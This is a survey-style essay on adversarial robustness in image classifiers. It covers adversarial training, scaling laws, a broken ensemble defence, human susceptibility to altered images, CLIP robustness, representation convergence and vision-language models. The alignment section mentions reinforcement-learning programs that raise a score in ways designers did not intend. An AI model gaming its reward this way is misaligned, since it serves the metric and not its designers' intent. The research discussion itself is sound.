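The table gives the top entries for three datasets, with ordinary networks for comparison. The CIFAR-10 figures date from April 2026 and the others from May 2026.

| | Limit per number | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, best network | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
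| ImageNet, best network | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 76.52% | 0% |

Robustness seems to reduce accuracy very little on CIFAR-10, but the comparison favours the robust network, which is much larger than the ordinary one and was trained on 300 million extra images made by an image generator. The best networks without any defence classify nearly all ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly.

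Nearly all the top entries use adversarial training. In symbols, it looks for the weights that minimise

average over training images of [ largest loss that any allowed change δ can cause on (x + δ, y) ]

where x is the image and y its correct label. Nobody can compute the largest loss exactly, so each training step runs a short attack, usually of ten steps, and trains on the result. This makes a training step about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one. The 2018 network that established the method has a robust accuracy of 44.04% in the ranking. Most of the progress since then has come from larger networks and more images, and no entry has overtaken the best network of 2024.

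*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports a robust accuracy of 71.0% on ImageNet for a network with a billion weights trained on a billion images, which would be more than 11 points above the best ImageNet network in the table. The figure is the developers' own, since the network was missing from the incomplete list of models that Croce and colleagues' software package provided in May 2026.

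A high score also applies only to the kind of change tested. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that tested 16 networks with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Robust accuracy was below random guessing when an image counted as correct only if the network withstood every attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which changing hue and saturation while keeping brightness fixed cut the accuracy of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to below 10%.

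Adversarial training can make a network worse at classifying images in ordinary bad weather. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog, an ordinary network scored 74.4%, and three adversarially trained ones scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. A common explanation is that adversarial training makes networks rely on coarse patterns, which fog changes most. Adversarial training does help when results are averaged over all kinds of damage to CIFAR-10 images, but the fog result shows that it is misleading to speak of robustness in general.

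### What adversarial training does to the representation

Like Ilyas and colleagues, Logan Engstrom and colleagues (2019) adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image, or of noise, until a network's representation of it matched that of a photograph. With an ordinary network, the result still looked like the starting image, but with an adversarially trained network it looked like the photograph. The robust network's representation therefore reflects what a person would see in the picture, while an ordinary network gives almost the same representation to images that look nothing alike.

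In 2020 Hadi Salman and colleagues tested whether such representations are useful for other tasks. They trained networks on ImageNet, then either trained a new last layer or fine-tuned the whole network on 12 other image datasets. The adversarially trained networks were often more accurate than normally trained ones on the new datasets, though the best strength of adversarial training varied between datasets. They were less accurate on ImageNet, where the team's ResNet-50 in the RobustBench list classifies 64.02% of unperturbed images correctly, 12.5 percentage points fewer than a normally trained ResNet-50.

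These networks probably encode fewer predictive cues than ordinary ones, since they give up the faint ones that Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features. Their representations are richer only in that the cues they encode are more stable. The experiments also test the reverse of premise 4. They show that making a network robust improves its representation, not that improving the representation would make a network robust. The improvement is also limited, since adversarial training raises shape bias on the cue-conflict test without making networks more sensitive to shape.

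MeanSparse is one of two entries in the rankings that come closer to testing the rival view, that networks should use less of the information in an image. It takes an adversarially trained network and removes small variations in its features around their average values. Added to the best CIFAR-10 network, it raised the AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack designed for MeanSparse then lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's.

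The other is *MIMIR* (2023), the method behind the top ImageNet entry. During pretraining, the network fills in hidden parts of images that an attacker has altered, and is penalised for how much information its representation shares with the altered image. The next entry uses the same network design without MIMIR, and its robust accuracy is only 0.12 points lower. With a smaller version of the design, the network trained with MIMIR scored 55.90% and one trained without it scored 56.16%. So the rankings contain little evidence that discarding information helps beyond what adversarial training achieves.

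### How far scaling can go

The view that scale is enough has had its most careful test under attack from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained eight sizes of one network design, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. The images came from generators of different quality. They then fitted a formula that predicts a network's loss from its number of weights N and number of training images D. For generated images as good as real ones, it is

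loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The terms with N and D shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays at 0.48. With 10²⁵ arithmetic operations of training, thousands of times what their best network used, the predicted loss is 0.53, nearly all of which is E.

The formula also shows how to divide computation between network size and training images. The best number of weights grows with the computation to the power 0.48, and the best number of images to the power 0.52. With a hundred times the computation, a developer should make the network about 9 times as large and use about 11 times as many images. Earlier developers had used networks that were too large for their datasets. With the same computation as the previous leader, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million and raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. Training with more computation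 produced the 73.71% that led the ranking in April 2026.

The formula, converted from loss to accuracy, predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. To test whether people would do better, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 test images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 each classified them. Assuming people would also classify correctly the 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

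Some of the altered images no longer showed what their labels said. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some of these showed no clear object at all. In about 39%, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, and the network and most of the raters made the same mistake. A benchmark that keeps the original labels marks the network wrong on these images even though it agrees with most people.

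Excluding the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%, and people's is an estimated 96.46%. About 72% of the images that fooled the network still showed their original object, so most of its failures were not due to invalid images.

The predicted limit and the human estimate agree closely, but both are uncertain. The human estimate comes from only three raters, who knew the purpose of the study. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that the images were designed to fool a network, not the raters. The predicted limit comes from extrapolating a formula very far. The formula implies that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. That is about four billion times the computation in the largest training run used to fit it. The formula also assumes the same training method and the same family of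 convolutional networks, so it gives little indication of what a different method could do.

Bartoldson and colleagues also found early signs that the attacks used in training produce invalid images. If so, adversarial training sometimes teaches a network to ignore a change that turns one object into another, which is the harm Jacobsen described with handwritten digits.

### Training on several tasks at once

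Chengzhi Mao and colleagues (2020) tested a version of premise 4 directly. They trained networks on several tasks with shared early layers, so that one representation had to support, for example, both labelling every pixel and estimating depth. They concluded that networks are easy to fool partly because they are trained on too few tasks.

Their theory starts from the fact that a small change to an image, of size ε, can raise the loss by about ε times the length of the gradient. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the average loss over M tasks, each of which has a gradient of length g. If the gradients all point the same way, the average also has length g, and extra tasks give no protection. If they are at right angles, the average has length

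√(M × g²) / M = g/√M

With four tasks, the same change to the image by an attacker does half as much damage, because the change that ruins the depth estimate does not affect the labels.

This argument covers an attacker who wants to damage every task at once. It doesn't show that attacking a single task, such as getting a photograph past a filter, becomes any harder. Mao and colleagues tested this case on street scenes and indoor scenes, and found that networks trained on several tasks were also harder to fool on a single one. However, Salah Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) later found that adding tasks without choosing them carefully gave a false sense of robustness, and that the choice of tasks mattered a good deal. Extra tasks may help, but the evidence for them is much weaker than for adversarial training.

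### Many resolutions and many layers

Combining several ordinary networks does little against attacks of the usual size. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, fine-tuned ten ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10 and averaged their predictions. The group was harder to fool than any single member, but at the standard limit of 8/255 its robust accuracy was still close to 0%. This only partly shows how joined networks like Zhang and Bottou's would fare under attack, because the ten networks shared the same ImageNet training and were combined by averaging predictions instead of training one last layer on all their representations.

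Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore designed a defence around human vision. The eyes constantly make tiny involuntary movements, and the image is sharp at the centre of the visual field and blurred towards the edge, so a person never sees an object as one fixed grid of pixels. To imitate this, they gave the network four copies of each image at once, with sides of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, all scaled back up to the same size. Each copy had its own random noise, small shifts, and slight changes in contrast and colour.

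They also used the network's intermediate layers. When an attack made the final layer classify a picture of a dog as a car, a classifier trained on the middle layers usually still classified it as a dog. So they trained a small classifier on each of many layers and combined their outputs with a voting rule called CrossMax, which stops one very confident classifier from dominating.

Suppose three voters score a picture of a cat, and an attack has fooled the third:

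| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Voter 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 20 |

The average score is 3 for cat and 8 for dog, so averaging wrongly picks dog. CrossMax first subtracts each voter's highest score from all of that voter's scores, which leaves cat and dog with 0 and −3 from the first voter, 0 and −2 from the second, and −20 and 0 from the third. It then subtracts each class's highest score from all of that class's scores, which changes nothing here because both are 0. Last, it takes each class's middle score, 0 for cat and −2 for dog, and answers "cat". When the voters are layers of a single network, it takes the third-highest score instead of the middle one.

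Without adversarial training, a voting ensemble of three such networks had a claimed robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Light adversarial training raised the claimed figures to 78% and 51%, higher than any entry in the ranking. The figures came from AutoAttack, run in a mode meant for defences that use randomness. The CIFAR-10 results were based on only 128 images, which gives a margin of error of about eight points. When the researchers altered an image without limit to make the network classify it as a particular category, the result looked like that category to a person. They took this as a sign that the network used the same kind of features as people.

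Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the published code and attacked it again. AutoAttack gave nearly the same result as before for a single network of this kind, but an attack designed around the defence gave a very different one.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 88.9% | 64.1% |
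| Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Robust accuracy under tailored attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The defence masked its gradients. When Zhang and colleagues plotted how the loss changes around an image, they found many spikes, mostly caused by the defence's randomness. The voting rule hid the gradient further. Their attack accounted for both, using only techniques that other researchers had already published.

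A simple check would have given a warning that the attack was unreliable. A researcher can replace the network's last layer with one that guarantees every image has a nearby image the network classifies differently, then run the attack on the modified network. A sound attack should succeed every time, but the one used in the original evaluation succeeded only 60% of the time.

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' report had a programming error that let the changes grow to ten times the permitted size, so its figures for the defence were too low. Fort found the error. The figures in the table come from the corrected version and cover 100 images per dataset. The strongest versions of the defence, which scored 72% and 78%, remain untested because Fort and Lakshminarayanan did not release them, but they depend on the same parts as the tested versions.

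Seeing an image at several resolutions may still be useful, since about 11% is more than the 0% of an ordinary network, though far below the 44% that adversarial training reached in 2018. But the result removes the best evidence that imitating human vision can replace adversarial training. It also weakens the argument that interpretable attacks are a sign of robustness, since attacks on this network often produced changes that a person could interpret, yet the network was easy to fool. The same was true of ME-Net, an earlier defence. *Where Does the Robustness Come from* (2020) had already found that combining predictions from several altered versions of an image held up badly against tailored attacks. The cortex-like front ends, which AutoAttack could not run on, still lack a test of this kind.

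### Changes that alter what people see

Small image changes designed to fool networks can also affect people. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues (2018) showed people altered photographs for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two categories. The alterations, which came from attacks on ordinary networks, made people choose the wrong category more often, but people were not fooled when they had more time.

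Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed participants two altered versions of one picture and asked which looked more like, say, a cat, although the picture did not show a cat. Participants picked the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two brightness steps. The effect was small, and participants were only choosing between two versions; they did not believe the picture showed a cat.

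Guy Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found a much stronger effect by attacking adversarially trained networks. The resulting changes to ordinary photographs were fairly small, but they made people report a different category. Bartoldson and colleagues note that extra time may not help people recover the right one. People were easier to fool when the changes came from a robust network. This fits the finding that robust networks record what people can see. To fool such a network, an attacker often has to change the picture in ways that matter to people as well.

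These results complicate the usual comparison between people and networks. An attack on a network can follow the network's gradient, but nobody can compute the gradient of a person's judgement. The experiments on people therefore all use image changes computed to fool networks, which may not transfer well. People may be less robust than they appear, though they are unlikely to be anywhere near as fragile as an ordinary network, which fails on essentially every image at the standard limit.

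### The comparison with AI alignment

Fort and Lakshminarayanan present their work as a step towards aligning machine vision with human vision. This is a small case of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In their account, a network learns people's way of classifying images only imperfectly from labelled photographs. It classifies new photographs, noisy ones and often unusual ones as people do, so the match looks complete, but an attacker who searches for disagreements finds them everywhere. Passing a fixed set of tests is therefore much weaker evidence than surviving an active search for failures. Salvatore and colleagues also use the language of alignment, calling the gap between the two sets of images "exponential misalignment". The comparison supports a pessimistic argument that Bartoldson and colleagues mention, that if researchers can't make a network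 reliable on ten categories of tiny pictures, making far more general systems reliable may be impractical.

The analogy with alignment is imperfect. Almost anyone can check an image label at a glance, while in the hardest alignment cases people may be unable to tell whether a system has done well. The standard limit on pixel changes is also arbitrary, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even people would fail the CIFAR-10 test one time in ten. Another objection is that a vision network fails because somebody attacks it, whereas an AI system could have the wrong aims without any attacker. Fort and Lakshminarayanan partly reply to this by pointing to similar exploits in reinforcement learning, where a program trained to raise a score may do so in ways its designers didn't want, so that the program itself is the attacker. Lessons about scale may not carry over, though. *The Impact of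 Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites work in which larger image networks were generally more robust on ImageNet, and other work in which larger language models were not consistently more robust.

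## Comparisons across large pretrained models

Larger scale has improved accuracy on unfamiliar images more than resistance to attack. Networks trained on hundreds of millions of web photographs cope with sketches and noise much better than networks trained on ImageNet, although nobody chose which cues they should learn. One explanation is that the extra images made their representations richer. If so, the practical advice is to collect more images. That explanation is hard to test, because large networks usually differ from small ones in training images, design and training objective all at once.

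### More images and larger networks

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 90 people with 52 networks on 17 sets of altered pictures. Wolff and colleagues later used this benchmark for their blurring experiment. The networks had trained on between one million and about a billion images. The best ones had higher average accuracy than people, but people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds and might have done better with more time.

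The number of training images had the largest effect. Standard convolutional networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images did better than a small vision transformer trained on one million. Changing the training objective mattered much less. Eight networks that learned without labels did about as well as ordinary networks trained with labels. Three of the eight coped unusually well with noise and low contrast, but so did ordinary networks trained on images altered in the same ways.

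More accurate networks did not always make more human-like mistakes. On 12 of the 17 image sets, the networks were more accurate than people, and the more robust networks did not match people's errors any more closely. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict pictures and blurred images), accuracy predicted almost perfectly how closely a network's errors matched people's. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, was much more accurate than people overall but made quite different errors. CLIP, trained on 400 million, was closer to people in both accuracy and errors.

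Two years later, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues (2023) reported a shape bias of 87% for a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, compared with about 96% for people. The figure comes from the cue-conflict test, and Doshi and colleagues found that some networks that scored high on this test did badly on object anagrams. Their finding weakens the common reading of the 87% figure as a sign that scale makes networks see as people do.

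### What made CLIP robust

CLIP was the first network to show large gains on natural distribution shifts, which nobody had created by altering images. Measuring those gains takes some care, because a network that is more accurate on ImageNet is usually also more accurate on shifted images. Researchers therefore plot the two accuracies for many ordinary networks, fit a curve β that predicts one from the other, and calculate

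effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

ImageNetV2 is a test set that researchers collected years after ImageNet by the same procedure. Ordinary networks lose about 12 percentage points on it, and CLIP loses about 6. If an ordinary network and CLIP both score 75% on ImageNet, but score 63% and 69% on ImageNetV2, the 6-point difference is CLIP's effective robustness.

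Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of captions in training, the use of written prompts in testing, and the training objective. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images, because training on a random part of a collection lowers accuracy on both test sets together, so the network stays on the same curve.

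To test whether captions make networks more robust, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained a CLIP network to match these images to their text, and trained the same kind of image network on the same images to predict the ordinary labels, so any difference had to come from the language. The CLIP network was about as robust as ordinary ImageNet networks of similar accuracy.

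Fang and colleagues also did the reverse, starting from 15 million Flickr images of the kind CLIP uses. They trained a network on the images alone, then searched the captions for category names and fine-tuned the network on the matching images, using those names as ordinary labels. This performed about as well as CLIP training on the same collection, without a language model. They conclude that the more varied images caused almost all of the robustness. Captions helped only indirectly, because web images already come with text and nobody has to label them.

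An experiment by Geirhos and colleagues supports this. They used CLIP to relabel ImageNet, then trained a ResNet-50 on the same images with the new labels. It was no more robust than a ResNet-50 trained with the original labels.

However, the networks in the captions experiment were weak. The best CLIP network trained on the recovered text classified only 31.5% of ImageNet images correctly, and language could matter more for a stronger network. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) also notes that the experiments covered low accuracies and calls the source of CLIP's robustness an open question.

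The result counts against the simplest version of the scale argument, in which any additional images help. It fits Teney and colleagues' point that more images of the same kind don't help a network choose between cues. But Fang and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their experiments can't show whether the varied images taught the networks new cues or led them to give better weights to cues they already encoded.

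### Whether large models converge

A stronger claim for scale is that large models all end up with the same representation. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) regard images and text as two projections of one underlying reality. They argue that a small model can manage with its own idiosyncratic representation of the images it has seen. As models grow and train on more varied data and tasks, fewer representations fit everything, so the models converge on one that reflects the statistics of the world.

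Huh and colleagues' evidence comes from comparing which items an image network and a language model represent as similar. For a photograph of a dog on a sofa, for example, they would find the ten photographs closest to it in the image network and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model. If three of the photographs belong with three of the captions, the overlap is 0.3. Averaged over many such pairs, overlap was higher for more capable models, even though the language models had never seen an image. The highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether the gap is noise or real disagreement between the models.

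Networks can also become more similar without representing the world more accurately. Geirhos and colleagues found that two very different network designs trained on the same images made more similar mistakes than two networks of the same design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on its stylised version. They suggest that networks trained on similar images find the same shortcuts. Large models are trained on largely the same web pages, so some of their agreement could come from shared flaws.

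The measured agreement between models depends on the metric. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects similarity scores for chance. After the correction, larger models still shared more neighbours, but centred kernel alignment, which compares all pairwise similarities at once, hardly increased with model size. This supports a weaker "Aristotelian" claim that models' representations match in which inputs are close together but not in their overall arrangement.

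Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute part of that. Researchers often compare many layers of two networks and keep only the highest similarity score. Shi and colleagues show that correcting for this selection can by itself remove the growth in similarity. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question, and point out that the original hypothesis claimed a much stricter kind of agreement than was tested.

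*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that different networks' representations match at both small and large scales in which items are related, but much less in the exact distances between them. Two networks might both place cats near dogs and far from lorries, but differ in how far away the lorries are. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but reports no consensus about what the representations are converging to.

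Scale may not be what makes networks agree. Hebart (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, broke down the similarity structure of 162 vision models into a small number of dimensions, such as one that might separate animals from tools, and counted how often each reappeared across models. The widely shared dimensions were easier to interpret and more closely related to an image's meaning. Differences in design, objective, training data, size and accuracy did not explain which dimensions were shared. Models with more of the shared dimensions better predicted human similarity judgements and activity in the monkey visual cortex. So there may well be a common core, but it isn't limited to the largest models.

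### Large networks and the visual cortex

If large networks were converging on the representation that brains use, the most accurate ones should predict brain activity best. They did for some years, but Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Can deep neural networks learn biological vision?* that the relation has since reversed. On Brain-Score, networks predicted responses in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, where they explained roughly half of the variation. Beyond that point, more accurate networks predicted the responses less well.

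Linsley and colleagues checked this on hundreds of networks from a public library, all trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet in a standard way. About 30% matched human accuracy on a carefully relabelled version of ImageNet, and four exceeded it. One of those four, EVA-02 (2023), fitted the monkey recordings no better than MobileNetV3 (2019). Among the less accurate networks, those with more training data fitted better. Among the more accurate ones, size, design and variety of training data did not predict the fit.

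The same reversal appeared in comparisons with ClickMe maps, which mark the parts of a picture that people consider important. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched these maps best, capturing about half of their variation. More accurate networks matched them less well and relied more on backgrounds and text in the picture.

Newer networks can still learn to match people. Linsley and colleagues report that the neural harmonizer, which uses these maps in training, also improved the fit to recordings from the inferior temporal cortex. Scale therefore doesn't rule out a human-like representation, but it no longer seems to produce one by itself. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) describes a more mixed result from Gokce and Schrimpf, in which more training data kept making networks' behaviour more human-like while the fit to brain recordings levelled off.

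A network that predicts brain recordings less well doesn't necessarily encode fewer cues. Mineault also describes an experiment in which Muzellec and Kar reversed the usual test and predicted the network's units from the brain recordings. This was harder than predicting the brain from the network, so the networks apparently encode features that the recorded cells do not. Adversarially trained networks were easier to predict this way. Mineault interprets these results to mean that ordinary networks find many brittle features that brains leave out, a view shared by those who think networks use too many features rather than too few.

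Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, seem to contradict this. They examined more than 200,000 dimensions in networks of varied design, found some that recur across networks, and compared those with human brain scans. Mineault reconciles the two findings by pointing out that such methods give most weight to the dimensions along which responses vary most. A network could share those with the brain and still have many dimensions of its own along which responses vary less.

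### Whether texture explains the match

The fit between networks and brains may also have less to do with recognising objects than researchers supposed, a claim that *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) makes in its title. Loke, Soerensen and colleagues had earlier studied this question in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures* (2024). They recorded electrical brain activity from the scalps of 57 people who saw 200 photographs in three versions: the original, the object cut out from its background, and a texture with the same fine patterns but no recognisable object. Each picture appeared for a tenth of a second.

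They then tested how well five networks predicted which pictures produced similar brain activity. The predictions were best when people looked at the textures. When people looked at the original photographs, the networks' responses to the textures predicted brain activity almost as well as their responses to the photographs did.

Loke and colleagues' result calls for caution because they generated the textures with VGG-19, an image-recognition network, so the pictures preserved the kind of information that such networks encode, and because participants only watched and did not have to recognise anything. But an experiment that did not depend on predicting brain activity from networks supports the same conclusion. Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022), in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, found that the areas of the human brain thought to underlie object recognition did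 not distinguish photographs from scrambled versions with similar features. People see the difference easily, so some other part of the brain must make the distinction. A network that matched those areas perfectly could still be unable to tell a face from a scrambled one.

Good fits to brain recordings are also common. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting* found that nine network designs predicted the recordings about equally well after training and fitting. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) found no connection between a network's Brain-Score and how human-like its texture representations were.

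A monkey's visual system is also an imperfect stand-in for a person's. Monkeys can learn to sort new pictures into animate and inanimate things, but Wang (2026) reports in *Visual Categorization* that they fail on categories defined by culture, so they behave more like networks trained only on images than like people. People probably get some of their knowledge about a picture from language and use, and recordings from a monkey can't be expected to contain that knowledge.

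These disagreements matter less for accuracy than for the claim that networks should resemble people. In Linsley and colleagues' measurements, networks that became more accurate also became less like primates, so good recognition does not seem to require a human-like representation. This counts against using human vision as the target. However, most of the evidence about accuracy comes from ordinary images, where a network could improve by using cues that fail elsewhere.

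### Which networks learn as people do

Learning a new category from a few examples also tests whether a representation is rich enough, because the learner has to find the relevant property among many others. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, asked 91 people to give gifts to two cartoon dinosaurs with opposite tastes. One dinosaur might like metal objects and the other everything else, and participants had to learn this from feedback on 120 pictures, each shown only once. In another task, 82 people chose between pairs of pictures to earn points that depended on a similar hidden property.

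The researchers gave the same pictures to 86 pretrained networks. They froze each network and, before every trial, fitted a simple linear model to the pictures seen so far, much like retraining a last layer on a handful of examples. All but three networks learned the tasks and predicted people's choices better than chance. CLIP networks ranked in the top seven places for predicting people's choices in the dinosaur task and the top six in the other.

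Vision networks with more weights tended to predict people better (rank correlation 0.48, where 1 is a perfect relation), as did those with more training images (0.52) and those that separated pictures of different objects more clearly. CLIP networks have the largest training sets, of 400 million to two billion images. To separate the effect of the training objective from that of the amount of data, Demircan and colleagues compared networks of the same size that other researchers had trained on the same 15 million images with different objectives. Networks trained to match captions predicted people better than those trained only to recognise altered copies of an image, and networks trained on both objectives did best.

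This doesn't contradict Fang and colleagues, who measured accuracy under distribution shift rather than similarity to human learning. Language may change which images a network represents as similar without making it more robust. Demircan and colleagues add that a caption gives a network more information than an altered copy of the image does, so networks trained with the two objectives did not receive quite the same information.

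The controlled comparison also undermined part of the survey. Across the 86 networks, better separation of the objects and closer resemblance to the tasks' true features had both gone with a better match to people. The networks trained without captions did better on both properties but matched people less well. These properties were therefore poor guides to what made a network learn like a person, which the survey alone could not have shown.

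### Single biases as predictors

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, reduced confounding by studying only one architecture. They compared 48 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet alone but with different methods, including adversarial training, stylised images and various forms of data augmentation. They tested each network on ordinary images, corrupted images, unusual renditions such as sketches, and images altered by an attacker.

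They then asked whether any of three differences between networks and people predicted the results. The first was shape bias. The second was how much accuracy a network kept when a filter left only coarse or only fine patterns in the image. For example, a network that scores 76% on ordinary photographs and 19% on photographs reduced to fine detail keeps a quarter of its accuracy. The third was the critical band, the range of pattern sizes in which added noise disrupts recognition. In people the band is one octave wide, so its coarsest patterns are twice the size of its finest. Networks have a wider band, so more kinds of noise disturb them.

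None of the three predicted performance across all the tests. Networks with a higher shape bias were almost always less accurate on ordinary images. They did no better on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A, where only networks that strongly favoured texture improved much. Networks that kept more accuracy on fine detail alone tended to generalise better. This was the clearest positive relation, and it ran in the opposite direction from human vision. Resistance to attack was unrelated to most of the other results, so a survey that used only one test would have missed a good deal.

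Gavrikov and Keuper think earlier studies found stronger relations partly because they mixed network designs or looked at only one type of training. In an invented example of how this can happen, three small networks have shape biases of 20%, 25% and 30% and accuracies on damaged images of 76%, 75% and 74%. Three networks trained on a much larger collection have shape biases of 50%, 55% and 60% and accuracies of 85%, 84% and 83%. Within each group, accuracy falls as shape bias rises. Across all six networks, however, the rank correlation is +0.54, because training on the larger collection raised both shape bias and accuracy.

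The same problem affects most comparisons of already trained networks, including Salvatore and colleagues' measurements on 18 networks and Geirhos and colleagues' comparison of 52. Statistical adjustments help a little but can't separate factors that nearly always change together.

Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison avoids some of these problems because its networks shared the same design and training photographs. But it covers only one design, of modest size, and tests the three biases one at a time, so it can't rule out that some combination of them matters. To test premise 4, a survey would have to freeze each network, measure which cues a new last layer could recover, and then compare networks trained on the same images. None of these surveys did that for robustness.

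### Models that answer questions about pictures

Many current systems join an image network to a language model so that users can ask about a picture in ordinary words. The image network turns the picture into a representation, which the language model uses to write an answer. A cue can go unused at this second step too, even when the representation contains it.

In *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased and Can We Steer Them?* (2024), Gavrikov and colleagues tested vision language models on the cue-conflict pictures. The models often had a higher shape bias than the image networks inside them. Rewording the question also changed the score, from as low as 49% to as high as 72%. Since the pictures stayed the same, both cues must have been available to the language model at least some of the time. This makes it even harder to treat shape bias as a fixed property of a network's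 representation.

In *Vision language models are blind*, Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues (2024) asked four leading systems of the time simpler questions, such as whether two circles overlap or how many times two lines cross. The systems answered 58.6% correctly on average, and the best scored 74.9%, whereas people would be expected to get them all right. The systems did nearly perfectly when the shapes were far apart. A simple classifier trained directly on the output of the image networks could solve the tasks, so that output contained the necessary information and the language models had failed to use it.

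In *Hidden in plain sight*, Stephanie Fu and colleagues (2025) found the same fault. They compared whole systems with the image networks inside them on tasks such as judging which of two points is nearer, or finding the same point in two photographs. Reading out the image networks' representations directly gave much better results than using the whole systems, which performed close to guessing. Fu and colleagues traced most of the loss to the language model, which fell back on answers that were likely from the wording alone.

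Newer systems have since replaced the ones in these tests, so the failure rates are a poor guide to how well current systems perform on visual tasks. The cause of the failures is still relevant to premise 4. Where the image network already encodes the answer, a richer representation would not help, but training the language model to use the existing one might.
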